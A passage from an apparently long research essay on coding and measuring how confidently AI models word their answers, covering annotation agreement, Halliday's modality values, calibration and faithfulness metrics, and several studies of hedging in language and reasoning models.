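Dividing c by L already corrects for the amount of speech, so multiplying by N makes the score rise with the number of interviews. If Dalio used ten negative and five emphatic words per 30,000 characters in every month, a month with one interview would score 10 and 5, and a month with five, the most he gave in any month, would score 50 and 25. The two scores would be perfectly correlated even though his way of speaking never changed.

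The model's scores are shares of sentences and don't have this problem. If Chen used the printed formula for the word scores, the comparison changed the scaling as well as the instrument. That would also help explain why Dalio's negative words correlated equally strongly with hedges, at 0.868.

Some of the sentences attributed to Dalio probably weren't his. Chen used a language model to separate guests from interviewers using only the transcripts. In a later paper, *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), Chen reports that this method attributed nearly all the speech in 35 Dalio interviews to the guest, and that using the sound recordings worked better. The later corpus contains 186,642 sentences that a model labelled for certainty. Two people also labelled some of the videos for whether the intended speaker took part. Their agreement was moderate to good, but it doesn't show whether the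 certainty labels are reliable.

Chen's examples are enough to reject a simple word count as a measure of commitment. But they don't show that the model's labels are accurate, and we can't treat the size of the fall as the size of the word list's error.

### How far people agree

Imamovic and colleagues quote two F-scores for human agreement on appraisal, 0.698 and 0.635, from Read and Carroll (2012), *Annotating expressions of Appraisal in English*. Read, Hope and Carroll had already published the annotation study behind these figures in 2007, under the same title. Two annotators who knew the theory well coded 38 newspaper book reviews, totalling about 37,000 words and punctuation marks. They could mark a stretch of text of any length and give it one of 32 labels.

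An F-score is a measure of overlap. If both coders mark a items, and each marks some that the other doesn't (b and c), then in the simplest case

F = 2a / (2a + b + c).

The agreement score is 1 if the annotators mark exactly the same items and 0 if they share none. Read and colleagues counted two overlapping stretches of text as a match. The annotators scored 0.698 on which words express appraisal at all, and 0.635 when a match also required them to choose the same one of appraisal's three branches: attitude (feelings and judgements), engagement, or graduation (how strong or precise an expression is).

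The annotators disagreed mostly about which words to mark. When they marked the same words, they chose different branches only 9 per cent of the time, which gives the score of 0.635 (0.698 × 0.91). For the most detailed labels, they chose differently 43 per cent of the time and the score fell to 0.395. Giving coders the same units in advance should therefore remove a large source of disagreement, although they would still have to decide which units contain no modality.

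Engagement matters more for confidence than the other two branches, and the annotators agreed on it less than on attitude.

| Category | F-score |
|---|---|
| Engagement as a whole | 0.507 |
| Counter | 0.603 |
| Entertain | 0.459 |
| Deny | 0.451 |
| Attribute | 0.427 |
| Endorse | 0.331 |
| Concur | 0.297 |
| Pronounce | 0.195 |

Pronounce scored low because the two annotators treated plain assertions differently. Both included phrases such as "certainly" and "it has to be said", but one also tended to include plain assertions with "this is" or "there will be", while the other required some emphasis. A study of overconfidence must avoid this confusion because it needs to distinguish plain assertions from boosted ones. A simple written rule could exclude plain assertions from Pronounce, since Martin and White class them as single-voiced.

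Discussion alone helped only a little. The annotators compared their disagreements halfway through, and their F-score for which words to mark rose by 0.033 in the second half.

### Can a program replace the second coder?

Imamovic and colleagues compared how language models and people code attitude, and left out engagement because they considered its hierarchy too complex. Twenty-four students coded sentences from 22 TED talks, and a senior researcher coded 440 of the sentences. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

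| | Students with each other | Students and expert | Three models, each with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Judgements of people | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Assessments of things | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with the expert more than the students did, but the comparison is a little unfair to the students. Each student score measures agreement among two students and the expert, so it also reflects disagreement between the students. None of the students was a native speaker of English, and a single expert supplied the reference. Even the models' scores are low, and Imamovic and her co-authors consider neither the students' labels nor the models' labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

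Some disagreement came from coding whole sentences. In one sentence, biologists get "furious" with a speaker because there is "absolutely" no evidence for life beyond Earth. One student coded "furious" and the other coded "absolutely". Imamovic and her co-authors suggest dividing long sentences into clauses. This would also suit coding for modality, because one sentence can combine a firm claim with a doubtful one.

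Researchers have also tried to automate coding with the wider frameworks. Eguchi and Kyle have trained a tagger to find engagement in academic English. Such a tagger learns to separate emphasis from plain statement from examples that people have coded, so it reproduces their distinction. It also needs testing on chatbot answers before anybody uses it to code them. In *Appraisal Analysis and AI Chatbots*, Križan and Barbič compared appraisal analysis by ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude with human analysis and found notable differences, but they used only one text.

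Programs that analyse Halliday's grammar as a whole are less developed. *Formalizing Style in Personal Narratives* (2025) quotes a 2019 survey that called them "experimental, domain-sensitive, and labour-intensive to adapt". A more modest use of software is to help people code by hand. *Almost Clinical* used the version of Halliday and Matthiessen's modality network in CorpusTool, an annotation program, to code a large sample under human oversight.

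### From three values to numbers

Halliday's scheme doesn't fix the distances between low, median and high, so which of two models has the higher average can depend on the numbers a researcher assigns to them. Suppose one model gives a high-value answer and a low-value answer, and another gives two median answers. If low, median and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. If they count as 30, 50 and 95, the first model averages 62.5 and the second 50. If median counts as 80 instead, the second model averages 80 and ranks higher.

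Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of answers at each value. For any scores l < m < h,

average = l + (m − l) × P(median or high) + (h − m) × P(high),

where P is the share of a model's answers. If a model has a larger share of high answers than another, and also a larger share that are median or high, its average is higher whatever the scores. If it leads on only one of these shares, the ranking depends on the scores and the researcher should say so.

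Turning the values into probabilities requires evidence from readers. Tao and colleagues asked for a single number for each phrase, but a reader may think "probably" fits anything from 60 to 80 per cent. Terranova and colleagues note that a few earlier studies described English probability words as distributions, but only for fixed sets of 15 to 20 expressions in restricted fields. They set out to do the same for language models' wording in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

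For the study, GPT-5 mini wrote answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence, from lowest to high. For each language, ten native speakers then marked a lower and an upper bound for how sure the AI seemed in each of 80 answers, such as "I can say with certainty that it's b". They were instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct. Every answer was correct, so the study can't show whether they would have followed that instruction for false ones.

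The average distance between the two bounds ranged from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. This distance measures how vague a phrase seems to one reader, but readers also differ from each other. For 11 per cent of the answers, the readers' intervals fell into groups with a gap between them. The share was 25 per cent in Japanese and about 1 per cent in Chinese. Most of the English splits came from one unusual reader, but at least two readers differed from the rest on "I guess d".

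To combine the intervals, Terranova and her co-authors fitted a beta distribution to each answer, which is a curve that spreads probability between 0 and 1. If reader i gives the bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, and F(x) is the share of the curve below x, the fit maximises

Σ log[F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)].

As much of the curve as possible should lie inside every reader's interval. This criterion can make a phrase look more precise than readers find it. If three readers give 50–75, 60–80 and 65–90, a narrow curve between 65 and 75 fits better than one as wide as the intervals, because it lies inside all three. The original intervals are a better guide to how vague the phrase is.

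Once people have rated enough phrases, a simple program can predict the ratings of new ones fairly well. The best program in the study found the most similar rated phrases and averaged their ratings. Its predictions were 7.5 percentage points from the centre of the readers' distribution on average, compared with 18.3 for a language model trained for the task. The answers were short and contained little besides the hedge, so longer answers would be a harder test.

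### Differences between languages

Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest phrases higher values than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the strongest phrases. Speakers of different languages agreed most on phrases of medium strength, where only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

Terranova and her co-authors take this as evidence of cultural and linguistic differences, but GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, not as matched translations, so its "high confidence" wording may have been weaker in Japanese. Showing bilingual readers matched phrases in both languages would help to separate the effect of the wording from differences between readers.

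The researchers also removed readers who failed attention checks, for example by putting the lower bound for a high-certainty phrase below 40 per cent. That left seven of the ten Hindi readers, eight of the ten Chinese and nine of the ten Japanese. Some of those removed may have been careless, but anyone who sincerely found a "certain" phrase weak would also have failed, so the remaining data may understate how much readers vary.

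### Which signals of confidence are best calibrated?

Terranova and her co-authors used the readers' distributions to compare hedged wording with other signals of confidence in 23 model versions with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

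On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options were best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedged wording, then the confidence percentages that models stated.

The order changed when the researchers removed the answer options and tested a smaller group of models. Hedged wording then had an error of 0.490, and the average probability of the words in the answer had an error of 0.537. Both are poor, and the researchers explain that word probabilities in free text partly reflect how fluent a sentence is. The ranking therefore doesn't hold in general. Poor calibration also doesn't mean that the readers' ratings are wrong, because a model can use "certainly" in its ordinary sense and still be wrong about the answer.

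### A proposed coding protocol

In *A stepwise method for annotating appraisal*, Fuoli offers a procedure for making appraisal coding more reliable and easier to replicate. The protocol below has the same aim, but it is a new proposal for measuring commitment in models' answers.

1. **Keep coders blind to the correct answer.** Remove any marks or comments showing whether an answer is right, and replace identifying names, dates and figures with placeholders. Mask the user's question and the rest of the answer in the same way, and let coders see both.
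2. **Use the clause as the unit.** One person divides the answers before anybody codes them. "I think X is the capital" is one unit, because "I think" only qualifies the claim. "X is the capital, but Y may be larger" is two.
3. **Code the type of modality before its value.** For probability, record the value, the orientation and the place of any negative. Give bare assertions and reported claims their own codes. Note separately whether a hedge seems to express doubt, politeness or an opinion.
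4. **Have two people code every unit independently.** They discuss disagreements only after the researcher has calculated agreement, and then write down the rule they used to settle each one.
5. **Report agreement for each category.** A single figure for the whole scheme can hide a category that the coders can't apply.
6. **Swap true claims for false ones.** The wording, and therefore the code, should stay the same.

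A small example shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose two people code 1,000 clauses, most of them bare assertions. Both code the same 20 clauses as low value, and each codes another 20 as low value that the other does not. If they agree on everything else, their overall agreement is 96 per cent, but the F-score for low value is 40 / (40 + 20 + 20), or 0.5. A researcher who reported only the 96 per cent would hide how often the coders disagree about the weakest claims.

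The swap needs real names, since placeholders would make the two versions identical. One coder sees "Canberra is probably the capital of Australia" and the other sees the same sentence with Sydney. Across the set, each coder gets half true and half false versions, so that one coder being stricter overall doesn't bias the result. The researcher should choose claims that can change without making the rest of the answer incoherent. Dates and figures are often suitable.

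Some codes will differ because coders disagree, so the researcher should check which version gets the lower value. Suppose the true and false versions receive different values in 24 of 200 pairs. If the false version gets the lower value in 12 of those 24, there is no sign of bias. If it gets the lower value in 20, the coders are probably responding to whether the statement is true, because a split at least that lopsided in that direction would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

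A program that assigns the codes should go through the same test, with each version in a separate session. If it gives false claims lower values, it will make confident errors look more cautious than they are.

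## Does a model's wording follow its accuracy or its internal confidence?

Once coders agree on how strongly an answer is worded, a researcher can compare that strength with the model's accuracy or its internal confidence. Models' wording follows both only loosely. Internal confidence is usually higher for unhedged sentences than for hedged ones, but the confidence behind any particular hedge varies with the type of question.

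### Scoring the same ten answers twice

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can be written as a formula. If n_b of the N answers fall into confidence group b, with average confidence conf(b) and a share acc(b) of them correct, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

The faithfulness score leaves correctness out and compares decisiveness with internal confidence. For an answer of L sentences s₁ to s_L,

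F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dec(sᵢ) − conf(sᵢ)|,

where dec is a sentence's decisiveness and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. A score of 1 means that the two match in every sentence.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, one sentence per answer, and get seven right. One states every answer without hedging, for a decisiveness of 1.0, so its calibration error is |0.7 − 1.0| = 0.3. The other writes "probably" in every answer. If "probably" counts as 0.7, that model's calibration error is 0.

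Suppose both models have an internal confidence of 0.9 on five answers and 0.5 on the other five. "Probably" is 0.2 away from the cautious model's internal confidence every time, so its faithfulness is 0.8, although its calibration is perfect. The other model's plain assertions are 0.1 too strong on five answers and 0.5 too strong on the rest, so its faithfulness is 0.7.

A third model with the same internal confidence could choose wording that matches that confidence, writing "almost certainly" (0.9) on five answers and "the odds are about even" (0.5) on the others. Its faithfulness would be 1, but its calibration would depend on which seven answers were right.

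| Wording | Correct answers | Calibration error | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions throughout | Any seven | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "Probably" throughout | Any seven | 0 | 0.8 |
| Matched to internal confidence | All five "almost certain" answers, two "about even" ones | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Matched to internal confidence | Two "almost certain" answers, all five "about even" ones | 0.5 | 1.0 |

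The wording in the third row would help a user most because it separates reliable answers from doubtful ones, yet its calibration error is higher than if every answer were marked "probably". In the last row, the wording matches the model's internal confidence perfectly but still misleads users about its accuracy.

If faithfulness is averaged over a whole dataset, a model with high internal confidence in nearly every answer can score well by never hedging. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* therefore groups answers by internal confidence and gives each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which is roughly what the models in the 2024 study scored without special instructions. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly, because they often hedged when their confidence was high and didn't when it was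 low.

The 0.5 that later studies treat as the score for wording unrelated to internal confidence is too low. A model that wrote "the odds are about even" in every answer would score 0.75 if its internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, since the average distance from 0.5 would be 0.25. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a model's wording follows its internal confidence. A correlation between the two would be better evidence.

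### What resampling measures and misses

Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan collected 20 further responses to each question, and a second model judged whether each was consistent with the original sentence. A consistent response scores 1, an unclear one 0.5 and a contradictory one 0. The estimate is the average score, so 17 consistent responses, two unclear and one contradictory give 18/20, or 0.9. The second model's judgements matched human labels on 98 per cent of 300 examples.

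An estimate from twenty responses is still noisy. If a model gives an answer exactly half the time, the estimate will be off by about 0.09 on average, so even perfect wording would score only about 0.91 on such answers.

Resampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that always gives the wrong answer "Sydney" gets an internal confidence of 1.0. Yona and colleagues accept this limit. They take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

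The judge also compares whole sentences, including their hedges, which causes a less obvious problem. One model in Liu and Cohan's study, Qwen3-32B, wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the estimate of its internal confidence was 1.00. It may have repeated its doubt 20 times without being sure of the birthplace. Weak hedges cause a similar problem. "It may be Canberra" doesn't strictly contradict "it may be Sydney", so a lenient judge could call the two answers consistent. Removing the modal expressions and comparing only the claims would avoid both errors.

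Negative expressions distort the other half of the score, decisiveness. The scoring model that Liu and Cohan used gave "unlikely" an average decisiveness of 0.20 and "almost no chance" 0.03, close to the probabilities people gave these phrases in a survey. But these numbers measure how likely the positive claim is, and "there's almost no chance that Sydney is the capital" strongly commits the speaker to the negative one. If a model wrote that sentence every time, its internal confidence would be 1.0 and its faithfulness 0.03, even though its wording matched its confidence. Halliday's scheme avoids this by recording the negative separately from the value.

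### The confidence behind each marker

Even if people misread a model's hedges, the model might use them consistently. A model that wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain would mislead a newcomer, but anyone who knew its habits could translate. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with a quantity they call marker internal confidence. For a marker E that appears in S sentences,

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s),

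where the sum covers those S sentences. It is the average internal confidence behind the marker.

Liu and Cohan calculated it for 13 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that included trivia, science exams and reading tests. They told the models to hedge precisely and to use at most one marker per sentence. The results therefore describe how models hedge on request, whereas *MetaFaith* found that models rarely hedge unprompted. Liu and Cohan kept markers that appeared at least ten times and counted "no hedge" as a marker.

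Within one dataset, the averages were fairly stable. A marker's average from one set of questions predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different dataset, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The averages for Qwen3-32B show how far a marker can drift.

| Marker | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Hard short facts (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
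|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Much of this drift seems to come from the difficulty of the questions. For eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a marker had a correlation of 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on each dataset. But a model that wrote "probably" out of habit, regardless of how sure it was, would produce the same pattern, because the average confidence behind the word would equal the model's average confidence on that dataset.

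The markers also differed little from one another in average internal confidence. Confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation of the markers' averages within a dataset was only 8 to 29 per cent of their mean. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, an instruction that makes hedges match human readings better. The instruction narrowed the differences between markers in all four models.

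Some of the instability may come from the list of markers. It includes "often", which expresses usuality and so doesn't belong with the hedges. GPT-5 wrote "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton" with an internal confidence of 0.25, while the average for "often" on the same dataset was 0.89.

Most models seemed to rank their markers in a stable order only when unhedged sentences were included. Liu and Cohan ranked the markers by average confidence on each dataset and correlated the rankings between datasets. The median correlation across the 13 models was 0.77 with unhedged sentences and 0.39 without them. Leaving them out lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Only Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B kept their stable rankings.

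A single category can change a rank correlation substantially. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and their order on one dataset is unrelated to their order on another, so the rank correlation is 0. If unhedged sentences rank highest on both datasets, adding them as a fifth category raises the correlation to 0.5, although the correlation among the four hedges is still 0.

### What this means for low, median and high

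These results count less against Halliday's three values than against the individual markers. For Qwen3-32B, internal confidence was higher with "probably" than with "possibly" on all 11 datasets, by 0.03 to 0.43. The rank correlation was only 0.27, but it also covers near-synonyms such as "probably" and "likely", which were never more than 0.05 apart, so a trivial difference could reverse their order. Both have median value in Halliday's scheme, so grouping markers by value removes that source of noise.

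The values still don't always fall in the expected order. On SimpleQA, "might" (0.61) ranked above "probably" (0.58), though "might" has low value and "probably" has median value. Liu and Cohan published detailed figures for only six markers, none of high value. They also found that the averages of larger models tend to form several clusters, which would fit a scale with a few steps, but they didn't check whether the clusters correspond to high, median and low.

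The values don't correspond to a fixed level of internal confidence. It averaged 0.86 when "possibly" appeared in a science answer and 0.66 when "probably" appeared in an answer about an obscure author. A user who trusted every "probably" more than every "possibly" would rank those two answers wrongly. Researchers can reasonably compare the values within one kind of task, but should measure internal confidence again for each new kind.

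Bare assertions usually had the highest internal confidence, which is why removing them changed the rankings so much. One exception was GPT-5 on the science questions, where its bare assertions averaged 0.74, below the 0.81 for its sentences with "most likely".

### Do the words follow accuracy?

A separate team, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), had already asked the same question about accuracy in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They tested seven models on seven datasets, including questions on mathematics, medicine and law. They defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model is right in 80 per cent of its "fairly certain" answers on the training questions, "fairly certain" counts as 0.8 on new questions.

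This method had an average calibration error of 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 18 points on other datasets. The percentages that the models stated when asked for their confidence had an error of 17 points. So a marker's past record predicts accuracy well within the same dataset, but no better than the model's own percentage on other datasets. The rankings also varied between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21. More accurate models used their markers more consistently, though seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

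A model's signs of confidence can follow its accuracy more closely when they have no other use. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned from synthetic data to put symbols for confidence or uncertainty beside claims in their reasoning. In three of four models, the final text had lower factual precision when the uncertainty symbols outnumbered the confidence symbols, falling from 0.35 to 0.25 in one model, from 0.44 to 0.40 in another and from 0.50 to 0.41 in the third. These symbols can't express politeness or soften a criticism, so the result doesn't carry over directly to words like "perhaps", which can.

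Wording has an average correlation of 0.21 with accuracy and a median correlation of 0.39 with internal confidence, but the two studies used different models and questions, so these figures don't show whether wording follows accuracy or internal confidence more closely. Wording can follow accuracy only to the extent that the model has learned something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A better test would use answers on which accuracy and internal confidence disagree, such as errors the model repeats every time and correct answers it gives only half the time. If the model asserts the errors and hedges the correct answers, its wording follows its internal confidence.

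### An accurate record of an unreliable word

Suppose a witness says "probably" sometimes when nearly sure and sometimes when guessing. A court reporter can take down every word correctly, but a lawyer can't tell from the transcript how sure the witness was about any one point.

Coding a model's modality works the same way. A coder who gives median value to every "probably" has measured the wording correctly, even if the model's internal confidence when it uses the word averages 0.58 on one dataset and 0.96 on another. That difference makes "probably" an unreliable signal of what the model would answer if asked again. It would be evidence against the coding only if the coder gave the same wording different codes.

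The codes for wording have to stay fixed. If they were adjusted to fit the model, so that "probably" counted as 0.96 in science answers, users wouldn't know about the adjustment and would still take "probably" to mean about 70 per cent. Adjusting the codes would also hide the mismatch that the researcher wants to find, because a model whose words are redefined to match its internal confidence would never appear overconfident or too cautious. Terranova and colleagues could report that internal, verbalised and perceived confidence don't align only because they measured each one separately.

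### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the working is full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, divided this working into steps and gave each step s a faithfulness score,

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|,

where D is decisiveness and C is internal confidence. They tested seven models on five sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and multi-step puzzles.

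A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the decisiveness of each step. Gani and her co-authors compared its scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.884 on 300 short factual answers and 0.629 on 759 longer texts. The first figure somewhat overstates the model's agreement with people, because the short answers used expressions from a survey of probability words, and the scoring instructions contained worked examples with five of those expressions, including "probably". Steps of reasoning are also less tidy than short answers, so the lower figure may better indicate how well the model scored them.

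Another difficulty is that one worked example in the instructions consists of two questions to the reader and has a score of 0.011, almost the lowest possible. A model checking its work may write "did I count that twice?", and the scoring model is likely to treat this as extreme hesitancy. A coder using Halliday's categories would find no claim to code, because the question asserts nothing.

This matters for the study's most striking result. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained further on two million examples of reasoning. The table shows the results on graduate-level science questions, with internal confidence estimated from the models' next-word probabilities.

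| | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.682 |

Reasoning training made both models sound much more hesitant. Llama's internal confidence rose slightly, while Qwen's fell, but by far less than its decisiveness. Gani and her co-authors conclude that the training adds cautious language without making it faithful to the models' internal confidence. The figures support that for the written reasoning as a whole, but they don't show that the models made their claims more weakly, because some of the drop in decisiveness may come from additional questions and checks. The ordinary models' high faithfulness scores don't show that their wording followed their confidence either.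 Ordinary Qwen's confidence and decisiveness were both high, so it could score well by stating nearly everything firmly.

Gani and colleagues also estimated internal confidence in two other ways. They resampled ten continuations from selected steps, and they combined word probabilities with the network's internal representation of earlier steps. The three estimates differed for the same working.

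| Average internal confidence | Resampling | Next-word probabilities | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.682 | 0.766 | 0.730 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.760 | 0.694 | 0.813 |

QwQ-32B is the more confident model by two of the confidence estimates and the less confident by the third. The choice of estimate also affects how closely wording appears to follow confidence. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with confidence estimated from next-word probabilities, but only 0.104 with confidence estimated by resampling. Gani and her co-authors note that next-word probabilities track the surface form of the text, which may be why they agree best with its wording.

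The scale for next-word probabilities is partly arbitrary too. The raw scores have no upper limit, so the researchers divided them by 8 and cut off anything above 1. A raw score of 6.4 becomes 0.8, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.64. Changing the divisor would change the faithfulness score even if the model stayed the same, but most rank correlations would not change.

Instructions that help ordinary models express uncertainty more faithfully barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models, although they improved accuracy. Training had more effect. On difficult expert questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.546 for faithfulness, and a version trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.785. That version sounded more confident than Qwen3-8B, but its next-word probabilities indicated less confidence, which brought its wording and its internal confidence closer together.

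### Changing the wording afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, change how strongly an answer commits to its claim while trying to keep the claim itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate confidence in the answer, either from its wording, from word probabilities or from the agreement among 20 repeated answers.
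2. Adjust the estimate using questions with known answers. An estimate μ becomes μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b), where logit(μ) = log(μ / (1 − μ)), σ is the inverse of logit, and w and b are fitted numbers. With w = 1 and b = −2.1, for example, 0.95 becomes about 0.70.
3. Look up hedges with roughly that level of perceived confidence in a prepared list.
4. Give the hedges and the original answer to a language model, which rewrites the answer.

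Yeh and her co-authors tested five models on three sets of questions. Using agreement among repeated answers, they reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59 per cent on average. When they fitted the adjustment on one set and applied it to another, the reduction was 30 to 62 per cent. The method worked better than asking the model to hedge, or than giving the rewriting model a target level without a list of hedges.

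These results show that a program can raise or lower commitment while largely preserving the proposition. They are weaker evidence about human readers, because the same three language models rated the hedges for the list and the rewritten answers, so any quirk in their ratings would affect both. Yeh and colleagues checked these models' ratings against human ratings of other hedged sentences, but asking people to rate the rewritten answers would be a stronger test.

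Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66 per cent in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently. They measure how far a reader would have to revise their belief on learning whether the answer was right, with more weight where readers agree on what the wording means. This compares wording with correctness, and involves internal confidence only if the user of the method chooses to estimate confidence that way.

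Matching a model's wording to its accuracy can conflict with matching it to its internal confidence. Suppose a model gives the same unhedged answer every time it is asked a question, but only 70 per cent of such answers are right. If "probably" conveys 70 per cent confidence, adding it to every answer lowers the calibration error from 0.3 to 0, but also lowers faithfulness from 1.0 to 0.7. Liu and Cohan note that in earlier research, methods aimed at accuracy often made wording less faithful.

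Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness, partly because they doubt that models can separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a model is typically more confident in the right one 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In their simulation, where this figure was 71 per cent and a quarter of the answers were wrong, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent meant withholding 52 per cent of the correct answers. Hedging lets the model keep those answers and mark them as doubtful. They also argue that matching words to internal confidence should be more achievable, because everything required is already inside the model.

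Training a model to match its wording to its internal confidence is hard. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with hedges matched to their resampled confidence. But Yona and her co-authors point out that a training set is fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. An example that answers "I don't know" about a fact the model knows teaches it to express false doubt. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, and sound faithful without using its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues' three estimates also disagree, so a developer has to decide which kind of internal confidence the words should match before writing any examples.

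## Can modality categories catch overconfidence that uses no modal words?

A model that answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia" sounds sure of itself without using a modal word. Halliday's high, median and low values describe modal expressions, so a coder who searched for high-value wording would find "Sydney is certainly the capital" but miss the plain version. Most overconfident answers contain no modal words, partly because of how developers train models.

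### Why "it's certainly so" can be weaker than "it's so"

Halliday and Matthiessen describe a scale from "isn't" to "is". "It's so" is at the positive end, while "it's certainly so" is just short of it and treats the matter as one that needed judging. This is why they remark that people only say they are certain when they aren't. For example, someone standing in a downpour would say "it's raining" rather than "it's certainly raining".

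The remark goes a little too far, because "certainly" suggests that somebody might question the claim, and that person may be the listener rather than the speaker. A doctor with a clear test result may tell a worried patient that a lump is "certainly harmless" to answer the patient's fear. Either way, a bare assertion has no value on the scale, so a coder has to decide how to treat it.

### Three ways to code a bare assertion

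Suppose a model gives this invented answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge:

> The bridge opened in 1930. It carries trains as well as cars. It is certainly more than a kilometre long, and it probably took about eight years to build. The design may have come from a bridge in New York.

The answer makes five claims. Two are bare assertions, and the other three are of high, median and low value. A researcher could leave out the bare assertions, count them as high, or give them a fourth level above high. The table below shows the average under each option, with low, median and high scored as 40, 70 and 90, and the fourth level as 100. It also shows the effect of deleting modal words from the answer.

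| | Left out | Counted as high | Fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 66.7 | 76 | 80 |
| Without "certainly" | 55 | 76 | 82 |
| Without any modal words | No score | 90 | 100 |

Deleting "certainly" lowers the average under one method, raises it under another and doesn't change it under the third. Whether the edit appears to make the answer more confident therefore depends on the method, not on the scores chosen for the three values.

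A study of modal expressions themselves, such as *Almost Clinical*, can reasonably leave out bare assertions. But if a study of overconfidence leaves them out, answers with no hedges get no score, and those are the answers that matter most to it.

The decisiveness scales in earlier sections come closest to giving bare assertions a high score. Liu and Cohan's instructions give "The answer is 100" the maximum of 1.0, so adding "certainly" could not raise its score. The instructions that Gani and colleagues used also give the maximum to any answer that avoids the question, so "I can't help with that" would score as high as a confident claim. A coder using Halliday's categories would leave that refusal out, because it makes no claim about the subject.

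### Do readers hear more certainty in "certain"?

A fourth level is justified only if readers find plain statements more certain than high-value ones. Teigen and Juanchich, in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared the two in nine experiments with 2,784 participants. In one, Alfred says that the distance between two towns is 50 miles, and Bruno says "I am certain" that another distance is 50 miles. In both this experiment and a second one, 58 per cent of participants thought the speaker who made the plain statement was more confident.

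They also tested "certainly" by asking whether people would accept a statement without checking it. On a scale where 4 meant that no check was needed, "Anna has three kids" averaged 3.46 and "Anna certainly has three kids" averaged 3.07. Adding "surely" to "Jack owns two cars" lowered the average by more, from 3.24 to 2.29. However, these ratings measure belief in the claim, not perceived certainty.

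Participants sometimes trusted "it is certain" more than a plain statement. When one climate scientist said that the sea level would rise by 50 centimetres and another said "it is certain" that it would, 69 per cent of participants found the second more trustworthy. Only 42 per cent did when the second scientist said "I am certain" instead. In the last experiment, participants gave a temperature forecast an average probability of 69 per cent when it was plain, 65 per cent with "I am certain" and 74 per cent with "it is certain". Only the difference between "I am certain" and "it is certain" was statistically reliable.

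So the rank of a bare assertion depends on orientation and on the kind of claim, and always ranking it above high modality would be wrong for some forecasts. It is safer to give bare assertions their own code and report how common they are. A researcher who needs an average can calculate it twice, once with bare assertions ranked equal to high modality and once with them ranked above it, and see whether the conclusion changes.

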